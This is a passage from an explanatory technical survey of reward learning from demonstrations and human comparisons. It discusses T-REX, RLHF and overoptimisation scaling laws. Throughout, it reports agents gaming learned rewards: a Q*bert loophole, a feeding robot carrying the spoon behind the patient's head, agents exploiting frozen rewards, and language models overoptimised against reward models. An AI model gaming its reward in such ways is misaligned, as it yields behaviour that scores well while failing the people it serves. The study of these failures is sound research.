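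The best demonstration is a demanding standard here because the demonstrators were erratic. On Hopper, for example, the best one scored almost four times the average. T-REX's failure to reach even the average on Walker and lunar lander is more worrying. But Shah and colleagues were proposing a competing method and did little tuning, so T-REX might have done better with more tuning. They also sorted its demonstrations into only four levels of quality, which is less informative than a full ranking.

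T-REX did better when Shah and colleagues varied the quality of the demonstrations by removing some of the best or worst ones. It continued to beat the best remaining demonstration on cartpole and did exceptionally well on HalfCheetah. But the cartpole agent moved the cart sideways much more than in the demonstrations. This is an improvement as measured by the true return, because the pole stays up, but a demonstrator who wanted the cart to stay in place might not consider it one.

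Shah and colleagues' own method tries to prevent such trade-offs by training the agent to improve on the demonstrations in every feature at once. Like Syed and Schapire's method, it requires someone to specify whether higher or lower values of each feature are better. The version that learns by interacting with the environment beat the demonstrations' average in all six tests. With the human lunar-lander demonstrations, which non-experts gave using a game controller, it scored 193. Those demonstrations averaged 173, and the best scored 303.

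## How a learned reward fails when an agent optimises it

An agent can beat P's best demonstration only by taking the fast route, but no data constrains the learned reward there, so the agent also risks failing.

Reinforcement learning adds to the risk because it searches for behaviour with a high learned reward, and behaviour can score highly either because it is good or because the reward overrates it. A more thorough search tends to find larger errors, even when the reward is no less accurate. Suppose an agent picks the top-scoring of ten equally good behaviours, and the learned reward scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. On average, the reward overrates the chosen behaviour by about 1.5. With a thousand behaviours, it does so by about 3.2.

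Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider what happens when the behaviours also differ in true quality. If true returns and errors are independent and normally distributed, the share of a predicted gain that is real is

variance of true returns / (variance of true returns + variance of errors).

If the true reward and the learned reward's error have equal variances, half of every predicted gain is real. The agent improves less than the learned reward predicts, but further optimisation never makes it worse. True performance falls only if the errors behave differently away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep favouring length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues mainly blame this kind of failure for overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps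 rising while the true reward falls.

### Q\*bert, Pong and Hero

T-REX's learned rewards extrapolated poorly in three Atari games, with very different results. Brown and colleagues found that the Q\*bert agent scored 32,346 by repeatedly getting an enemy called Coily to jump off the edge.

The agent clearly surpassed its demonstrator in true return, but its score is weak evidence that T-REX inferred what the demonstrator wanted. An agent rewarded only for staying alive scored over half as much, and T-REX's score doubled when it used the crowd workers' less accurate rankings. Less accurate rankings should not have helped if the score depended on understanding the demonstrations, although random variation between runs could also explain the difference. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues say their Q\*bert agent exploited "a known loophole" worth almost unlimited points. This agent might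 please a demonstrator who only wanted points, but it would not please one who wanted to show how to clear the levels.

A wrong reward can also produce good behaviour by luck. In a small grid environment in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), adding a second goal distorted the learned reward's outputs, but the reward still produced a good policy. In another altered environment, the learned reward would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, earning a true return of zero.

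In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games without a clear winner. The player lost in every demonstration, and a losing player who holds out for longer is often playing better. For a winning player, a longer game may be a worse one, since a 21–0 win can be as quick as a 21–0 defeat. This would explain why the agent lost only narrowly but did not learn to win.

In Hero, where the agent scored nothing, the player has to blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies. The screen with the lowest predicted reward showed a bomb killing the player and leaving the wall standing. Penalising that screen is sensible, but an agent that responded by avoiding bombs altogether would not get through the walls. This could explain the score, but Brown and colleagues did not test it. They attribute the failure to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game.

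### Accurate rewards that train bad agents

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such failures under much more favourable conditions. They trained an expert on the true reward and ran it with six levels of added noise, from none to completely random actions. They compared every pair of the resulting 324 trajectories, giving 52,326 correctly labelled comparisons. They then fitted a reward to these comparisons with the same kind of loss as T-REX and trained a new agent on that reward.

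The tasks were Reacher, in which an arm must touch a target, and two simulations of a robot caring for a patient, by feeding them with a spoon or scratching an itch. The results are averages over three runs:

| Task | Learned reward's test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
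| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for cases where the learned reward predicts new comparisons well but leads to poor behaviour when an agent optimises it. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing agent a higher score than the successful one (45.0 against 3.4 on Reacher, for example), so the reinforcement learning algorithm was not at fault. The agent did not need to surpass anyone, because the data already included the expert's noise-free runs, and a good clone of those runs would have done better.

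In most of the feeding robot's data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward could rely on the signed difference between their positions instead of the distance. Both measures reward movement towards the mouth, but the signed difference keeps rewarding movement in the same direction after the spoon reaches it. As a result, the robot carried the spoon past the patient's face and behind their head.

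The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun it as fast as possible, because fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data. Removing the features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved its performance. The same remedy did not help with feeding, where the robot needs the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

Adding more comparisons helped on one task but hurt on another. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 60%. On Reacher, however, the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7, even though test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%. Test accuracy is misleading here because the test runs come from the same source as the training runs, while the agent behaves in ways those runs don't cover.

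Tien and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true reward using EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. In one test, a larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the training data (0.210 versus 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that agents produced during reinforcement learning (0.707 versus 0.598).

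Missing information in the reward model can do even more damage. In another feeding test, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food, but only 4% when it could not. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. The 97% success rate is much higher than the 60% in the main experiment, so the results are sensitive to details of the set-up.

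HalfCheetah was easier. With 7,140 comparisons, the agent reached a true return of 2,968, compared with 3,447 for an agent trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. T-REX, D-REX and SSRR had many of their clearest successes on robots that only had to move forwards, so those results may be weak evidence of how the methods perform on tasks with more complicated aims.

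### Training a second agent on the same reward

Some methods learn the reward from comparisons of an agent's behaviour while that agent trains. The agent may then do well even if the final reward could not train another agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the final reward and training new agents on it from scratch.

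On HalfCheetah, the researchers used 2,000 comparisons and varied how long the original agent trained, from one million to eight million steps. Longer training improved the original agents, but new agents trained on the resulting rewards did worse. For each training length, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one unlucky run.

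Their explanation is that a skilled agent supplies mostly skilled behaviour for comparison. The reward model learns to distinguish good runs from slightly better ones, but little about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new agent starts with bad behaviour, so it needs the guidance that the reward model lacks. AIRL's rewards can be hard to reuse for the same reason. T-REX always trains a new agent on a frozen reward, which is another reason to include some very poor demonstrations in its training data.

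More recent results are better but still depend on how long the new agent trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting an existing reward function with feedback. New agents trained on the corrected rewards performed nearly optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the new agent trained for many more steps than the researchers had used to correct the reward. The paper recommends using the same number of steps for correcting the reward and training the new agent, which limits how far a better algorithm or more computing power could improve the agent.

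### How far an agent can optimise before it gets worse

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from this model, then optimised a language model against each one and tracked the gold reward.

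They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its current and original output probabilities. They used two kinds of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The gain in gold reward followed these formulas:

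best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly the learned reward becomes misleading. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. For reinforcement learning, the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

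The original models had learned from human demonstrations, so a positive gain means doing better than imitation, at least by the gold model's scores. An agent can therefore surpass its starting point with an imperfect reward if it stops optimising early enough. Without the gold reward, though, an engineer cannot tell when it should stop, because the learned reward keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers and confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so agents could optimise against them for longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance, although the researchers tried only two sizes.

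*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the scaling formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline from overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

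√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds about log M, the data can no longer support further improvement. The experiments tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). Over that range, M grows 500-fold but √log M grows by only 40%. The √log M formula fitted the peak gains well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, but log M fitted almost equally well, at 0.990. The experiments therefore show that returns diminish sharply, but are less decisive about the exact curve.

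The theory behind the formula also leaves out generalisation, which T-REX depends on. It treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so comparisons give no information about an answer that nobody compared. In the room, ranking the medium route above the slow one would give no information about the fast one. A reward that generalises through features such as speed could do better than this theory allows if it generalises correctly, or worse if it doesn't.

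Reward models that reason before they judge can also fail when an agent optimises them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model about which of two human-written stories was better. But when language models were trained to write stories using the judges' feedback, the immediate judges produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. With one reasoning judge, the story-writing model's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

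The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold model was also an immediate judge, which could have biased the comparison towards immediate judges. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Even so, test accuracy was as poor a guide here as in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks.

### Updated and frozen rewards

AIRL and GAIL are less exposed to this kind of exploitation during training, because they keep updating the discriminator on the agent's latest behaviour. Suppose the learned reward is mistakenly high for a fast route that ends in a crash. When the agent starts taking that route, the discriminator learns that only the agent takes it, and the reward for it falls. But the reward also falls if the fast route is the best one, because the demonstrator never took it.

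T-REX's frozen reward has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Nothing pulls the agent back to P's habits, but nothing corrects the reward when the agent finds a mistake. With speed as T-REX's only feature, the two methods would give these true returns:

| Method | Fast route returns 9 | Fast route crashes and returns −5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, with the reward updated during training | 2.9 | 2.9 |
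| T-REX, with a frozen reward | 9 | −5 |

AIRL loses this protection when training ends and a new agent is trained on the final reward, because that reward is now frozen too. McKinney and colleagues mention an IRL method by Ni and colleagues whose rewards did train new agents successfully, but those agents only matched the expert.

### Ensembles, penalties and fresh labels

One remedy is to train several reward networks and average their outputs. McKinney and colleagues tried this in a two-room grid where the agent earned reward for staying in one room. The original agents rarely visited the other room, so individual networks sometimes gave its squares very high rewards by accident. With a single network, some new agents trained on the learned reward did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With five networks, every new agent did at least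 as well as its original.

If the networks' errors are independent, averaging five networks reduces the error by more than half compared with using one. Averaging does not help when all five learn the same mistake from the data, as they probably would with the feeding robot's spoon. T-REX already averaged five networks in its robot experiments, but it still failed on Ant.

A more cautious approach is to use the lowest score instead of the average. Suppose five networks give P's medium route a reward of 2 but disagree about the fast route, scoring it 5, 4, 3, 1 and −1. An agent that uses the average, 2.4, goes fast and earns either 9 or −5. An agent that uses the lowest score, −1, takes the medium route and earns 5. It avoids the possible crash but gives up the chance to beat P's best demonstration. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles and pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimisation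 in language models, though one found that ensembles did not eliminate it.

Penalising an agent for behaviour unlike the reward model's training data involves the same trade-off, and it brought little benefit in two experiments. Tien and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell the training data from the agent's later behaviour, froze it, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when behaviour looked unfamiliar. They tried four penalty strengths, and performance became worse. The frozen discriminator was also a learned model, with errors the agent could exploit.

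Gao and colleagues instead penalised the trained model's KL divergence from the original language model. The penalty kept the model closer to the original, but it did not increase the gold reward at any given divergence. Its effect was much like stopping training early, which is useful only if the engineer knows roughly when to stop. Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might give a different result.

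Fresh labels are more promising in theory because they can correct the reward where the agent now is, without penalising it for leaving the demonstrations. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If an agent covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, every stage adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding the stages gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

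The extra gain over a single stage is βd log k, so each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes retraining on fresh feedback as slowing overoptimisation with diminishing gains. The formula is a prediction that assumes α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. It cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages.

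In a preliminary test of whether new labels would help, Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten new trajectories from the latest agent, compared them with each other and with the older data, and continued training both the reward and the agent. After 50 rounds, the reward still predicted comparisons accurately, but the agent still performed poorly.

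## Comparing the agent's own behaviour during training

A judge can also compare clips of the agent's own behaviour, from the start of training until the end. Christiano and colleagues scaled this approach up to large neural networks in 2017, two years before T-REX, and it needs no demonstrations. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to earn more of the current learned reward.
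2. The program picks pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour. A person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
3. The reward networks train on all the answers so far, with the same Bradley–Terry loss as T-REX.

The program favours pairs of clips on which its three reward networks disagree. It also assumes that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better.

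T-REX's judge sees only the demonstrations. When the judge instead compares clips of the agent's behaviour during training, the clips improve as the agent does, so the comparisons stay near the agent's current level. This continues even after the agent has passed anything a demonstrator could do, because judges can recognise the better clip without being able to perform the behaviour themselves.

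Suppose P is the judge and the first clips show only slow and medium runs. A reward based on speed then leads the agent to take the fast route, as T-REX's reward did. But this time P watches a fast run. If it ends well, P prefers it and the agent goes on earning 9. If it ends in a crash, P ranks it last. Provided the reward network can detect crashes, the agent then returns to the medium route and earns 5, whereas T-REX's frozen reward would have left it earning −5. However, P can only correct behaviour that the agent tries.

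### The first results

Christiano and colleagues had no demonstrator to surpass, so they compared their agents with agents trained on the true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from a simulated judge, which always chose the clip with the higher true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward.

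Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each. In Enduro, the judges rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent outperformed one trained on the game's score. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People took three to five seconds per answer, so each task took 30 minutes to five hours of their time. The human results are less certain than the simulated ones because they come from a single run per task.

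The researchers also tested agents using only comparisons from the beginning of training, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. T-REX's Pong reward, also learned from fixed data, had a similar fault. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people should give feedback throughout training. Their test conditions were harsher than T-REX's, though, because early clips show only a beginner's behaviour, while T-REX's demonstrations came from successive stages of an agent's training.

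### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons help little if the agent never does anything worth preferring. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require long exploration. They therefore had the agent first imitate demonstrations by an expert game tester, then train on a reward fitted to comparisons of clips of its own behaviour, each about 1.7 seconds long. Throughout training, an extra loss term pushed the agent to value the expert's actions above the alternatives.

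In some versions, the program also creates comparisons automatically by labelling a clip of the expert as better than a clip of the newly cloned agent. These labels helped in the games that need exploration but hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy of tunnelling through the wall and bouncing the ball behind it.

With about 1,000 comparisons, the agents already outperformed pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Surpassing the expert was harder. The next table gives the average scores of agents trained with 6,800 comparisons by a simulated judge, plus the automatic labels. It also shows the same algorithm trained on the game's score, and the T-REX results:

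| Game | Expert's best | Ibarz and colleagues | Same algorithm, true score | Best T-REX demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 79 | 85 | 310 | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 | – | – |
| Pong | 0 | 19 | 11 | −6 | −2.0 |
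| Private Eye | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 | – | – |
| Q\*bert | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 | 600 | 747.3 |

Ibarz and colleagues say that their agents surpassed the demonstrator in two games, Pong and Enduro. Brown and colleagues, in the T-REX paper, also count Breakout, because the agents' average score was slightly above the expert's best game. Breakout scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered tunnelling.

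The learned reward was only part of the problem, because even when trained on the true score, the same algorithm beat the expert's best score in only four of the nine games. The extra loss term may have held the agents back, since gradually removing it improved their scores at Enduro, but it also lowered their scores at Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agents depended on the expert.

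### An uneven contest with T-REX

Brown and colleagues contrast these three games out of nine with T-REX's seven out of eight. They also point out that T-REX needed at most 66 comparisons, while the earlier method needed 3,400. The difference is larger than that, because the scores they quote for the earlier method come from runs with 6,800 comparisons. But each T-REX comparison involves two whole games, while a person can judge about 750 pairs of short clips in an hour.

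The comparison is uneven. Brown and colleagues calculated that the demonstrations used by Ibarz and colleagues were on average 38 times better than their own. The best demonstration was about two and a half times better at Breakout and almost 170 times better at Seaquest.

Comparing each method's scores with the other's demonstrations reverses the result. Of the seven games that both groups tested, the agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues scored higher than T-REX's best demonstration in six, while T-REX scored higher than the expert's best game only in Breakout. The number of games in which an agent beats the demonstrator therefore depends heavily on who gave the demonstrations, although this comparison does not show how either method would have done if trained on the other's. In direct comparison, T-REX scored higher than the agents of Ibarz and colleagues in three of the seven games and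 lower in four, but its scores are the best of three runs and theirs are averages.

### Human judges and frozen rewards

Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents on answers from human contractors. These agents usually did about as well as those trained by the simulated judge, but clearly worse at Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors chose the wrong clip 5–10% of the time, which mattered mainly in Montezuma's Revenge. Their preferences also differed from the game's score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised dying, which the score does not, and the agent became passive.

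To test whether the comparisons had to continue, the researchers froze the reward from their most successful runs and trained new agents on it. This did not work significantly better than the original training in any game. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the new agents found loopholes that raised the learned reward while the true score collapsed. Such failures lasted only when the reward was frozen. When comparisons continued, the judge could mark down a loophole soon after the agent began to use it.

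This result is better evidence for fresh labels than Tien and colleagues' preliminary test, in which 50 rounds of new comparisons did not correct the agent's behaviour. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Tien and colleagues' agents began with a reward that had already produced the wrong behaviour, while these agents began by imitating an expert.

### One reward for both kinds of data

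Ibarz and colleagues use demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, as does DemPref, a 2019 method by Palan and colleagues. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025; a different Brown from the one who developed T-REX) objects that the learner may forget what the demonstrations taught it. The paper's method, LEOPARD, fits one reward to all the data at once by turning each kind of data into a ranking. A comparison ranks one clip above another. A good demonstration ranks above everything the agent does, and a deliberately bad one ranks below. The demonstrations can also be ranked among themselves.

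The loss is

−Σ log [exp(βR(τ)) / (exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′)))] + a smoothness penalty.

The outer sum covers every trajectory or clip τ ranked above at least one other, and the inner sum covers each τ′ ranked below it. R is the total learned reward, and β describes how reliable the feedback is. The smoothness penalty is the average squared change in reward from one step to the next. For a single comparison, the fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability. For a demonstration ranked above ten agent runs, it is the probability of picking the demonstration out of all 11. With β = 1, the loss is 2.40 if all 11 have the same reward and 0.40 if the demonstration's reward is three points higher than each of the others. As in T-REX, the denominator includes only trajectories the program has collected.

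Brown, Ek and Mullins prove that if the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the reward agrees with every ranking in the data. This is reassuring if the rankings are right, but LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above the agent's current and future behaviour, and that ranking becomes wrong once the agent surpasses the demonstrations. From then on, a correct reward cannot have a loss below log 2.

Suppose P supplies one slow run and one medium run, with the medium run ranked higher, and the agent has tried the fast route once. LEOPARD ranks medium first, slow second and fast last, because it places demonstrations above the agent's own runs. Assume the reward is a weight multiplied by speed, and ignore the smoothness penalty and the way LEOPARD weights different data sources. The best-fitting weight is then about −0.67, so the agent goes slowly and earns 2. If a judge compares the fast run with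 the slow one and prefers the fast run, the weight rises to exactly zero, and a second such comparison makes it positive. Enough comparisons can therefore outweigh the mistaken assumption that the demonstrations are better. An engineer who knows that the demonstrations are poor could instead enter only their ranking, without placing them above the agent's runs.

LEOPARD's experiments used a simulated judge and demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward. They therefore test how well the method uses a small amount of good data, not whether an agent can surpass a poor demonstrator. The mixed condition used half as many comparisons and half as many demonstrations as the single-source conditions. The table gives mean true returns over 16 runs, with standard errors:

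| Data | HalfCheetah | Cliff walking | Lunar lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Demonstrations only | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Half of each | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |

The mixture had a higher average than comparisons alone on all four tasks, but higher than demonstrations alone on only two. Most of these differences are small relative to the standard errors. The only clear result is that comparisons alone failed at cliff walking, a grid task in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping off an edge. Even on that task, the researchers excluded a few runs with very large losses from the conditions that used demonstrations.

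There is stronger evidence for using demonstrations and comparisons together rather than in sequence. Brown, Ek and Mullins also trained a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL on the demonstrations, then refined its reward with comparisons. At its best setting, this method reached 1,540 on HalfCheetah and −766 on Ant, far below LEOPARD's 5,650 and 2,630. The same IRL method trained only on demonstrations, but with twice as many, reached 1,790 and 1,780. On Ant, the comparisons may therefore have erased much of what the network had learned from the demonstrations, as the researchers feared, although the smaller number of demonstrations could also explain part of the drop.

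### How people compare clips

All these methods assume that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this assumption against a model based on regret, which measures how much worse a clip's decisions are than the best available ones.

The two models can rank clips differently when the clips end before the task does. Suppose a delivery van starts five moves from its destination. It loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for arriving. In one clip, the van makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In another, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. The summed-reward model ranks the first clip higher. The regret model ranks the second higher, because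 the best final score the van can still reach is 45 after the second clip and 41 after the first.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the rewards in a similar grid game and asked them to compare paths. They also tried to steer some groups towards one model or the other. The table gives the share of choices that each model predicted correctly:

| Attempt to steer people | Summed reward, control group | Summed reward, steered group | Regret, control group | Regret, steered group |
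|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant totals | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training in the same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in a different game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people's choices towards summed reward, so the wording of a question can affect what an agent learns. The evidence is limited because most groups had only nine or ten people, and they judged simple games whose rewards they already knew.

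Getting people to follow the assumed model did not always help. People trained to judge by summed reward in the same game gave answers that fitted the model much better, but rewards learned from their answers led to near-optimal behaviour less often than rewards learned from the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from summed totals alone.

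If people judge clips by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward, the "reward" it learns for each step is the advantage, because a clip's regret is minus the sum of its actions' advantages. An agent that maximises this reward still behaves optimally in the original environment, because the total advantage is never above zero and only optimal behaviour reaches zero. But like the advantages that AIRL learns, this reward may not transfer to a new environment.

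Judging by regret is also harder, because the judge has to know how well the task could still go after the clip ends. A judge who doesn't realise that the fast route is best might treat the first steps towards it as a mistake. Complete runs avoid this difficulty, and if they start in the same place and chance plays no part, ranking them by regret gives the same order as ranking them by return. This objection therefore applies less to T-REX's rankings of whole demonstrations than to comparisons of one-second clips.

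Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that a regret model should also record which policy produced each clip. Suppose two policies take the same good action, but one then does the rest of the task badly. Without these policy labels, the learner may attribute the poor outcome to chance. Their method, PPL, uses the labels to train a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward.

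PPL was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recorded clips from a mixture of policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. Each task had two sets of comparisons, making 12 tests. PPL succeeded more than half the time in ten of them, so it usually surpassed the better of its sources. A method that learned a summed reward did so in seven, and imitating the preferred clips did so in six. The judge was a program that had mastered every task and compared clips by regret, exactly as PPL assumes. The results show how far an agent can get with a judge much better than the demonstrators, but human judges may be less skilled and less consistent.

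## Evidence from language models

For a language model, a demonstration is a written answer to a question or request. Behavioural cloning is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict the demonstrated answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model surpasses its demonstrators if judges prefer its answers to theirs, or if it scores higher than they do on a test.

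Unlike a simulated robot, a language model may already have learned more from pretraining than its demonstrators know, so a good score doesn't show that a learned reward produced it. Researchers also tend to compare a new method with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data, because SFT is the method they hope to replace. But SFT sometimes makes a model worse, so a new method can beat it without improving on the original model.

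### Answers that judges preferred to the demonstrators'

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, first fine-tuned models on Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. They then trained a reward model, using the Bradley–Terry loss, on about 65,000 human comparisons between two summaries of the same post. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

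Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only by supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. The larger model had learned more from pretraining and had imitated the same human summaries, so neither pretraining nor imitation explains the smaller model's success. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model even more often. These were longer than the human ones, and labellers tend to like longer summaries, but they still preferred the model's summaries about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length.

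The demonstrators were Reddit users summarizing their own posts, so they were not hard to beat. The comparisons also added thousands of hours of careful human judgement that the SFT models did not receive. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, which would have allowed a fairer test of SFT.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used better demonstrators in *WebGPT*. People answered questions by searching the web through a text-based browser, and a version of GPT-3 learned to use the same browser from about 6,000 of these demonstrations. The researchers trained a reward model on about 21,500 comparisons of answers. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit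 answers 69% of the time.

WebGPT also isolates the effect of the learned reward unusually well. Judges preferred the highest-scoring of 64 answers, as ranked by the reward, to a single answer from the same fine-tuned model 68% of the time. Both answers came from the same model, so the improvement came from selecting with the reward. Training the model on the reward by reinforcement learning helped less, and judges preferred its answers to the fine-tuned model's 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues note that a model trained only by imitation would not normally win more than half of its comparisons with the demonstrators, although it might if it made fewer random mistakes than they did.

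Both experiments compared each model answer with one human answer to the same question. They therefore show that the models beat a typical demonstration, but not whether the models would beat the best answer that several people could write.

### A critic that looks for the expert

The preference experiments required new human judgements. Adversarial methods try to learn a reward from the demonstrations alone, mainly to teach models to reason, that is, to write out intermediate steps before answering. Where a program can check the final answer, engineers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. No such program exists for tasks like writing a poem or a financial analysis.

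Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, present a method called RARO for these cases. One language model plays two roles, a policy that answers questions and a critic that compares answers:

1. The policy reads a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer.
2. The critic sees this answer next to the expert's answer to the same question. After some reasoning of its own, it picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.
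3. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and, in the mathematics tasks, 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model on both roles, and the loop begins again.

Letting the critic declare a tie solves a problem that earlier adversarial methods share. Once the policy answers as well as the expert, a critic that has to choose between their answers can only guess, so the policy's reward becomes random. If a tie earns the critic 0.55, it does better to declare one whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%, and the policy then gets a constant reward of 0.6.

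Nothing in the loop rewards the policy for being better than the expert. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, regardless of which answer is better. If the policy's proofs became recognisably better than the expert's, the critic could learn to identify them as the policy's and reject them. Cai and colleagues derive RARO from the aim of making the expert's answers as probable as possible, so in theory the target is the expert's level, as it is for GAIL.

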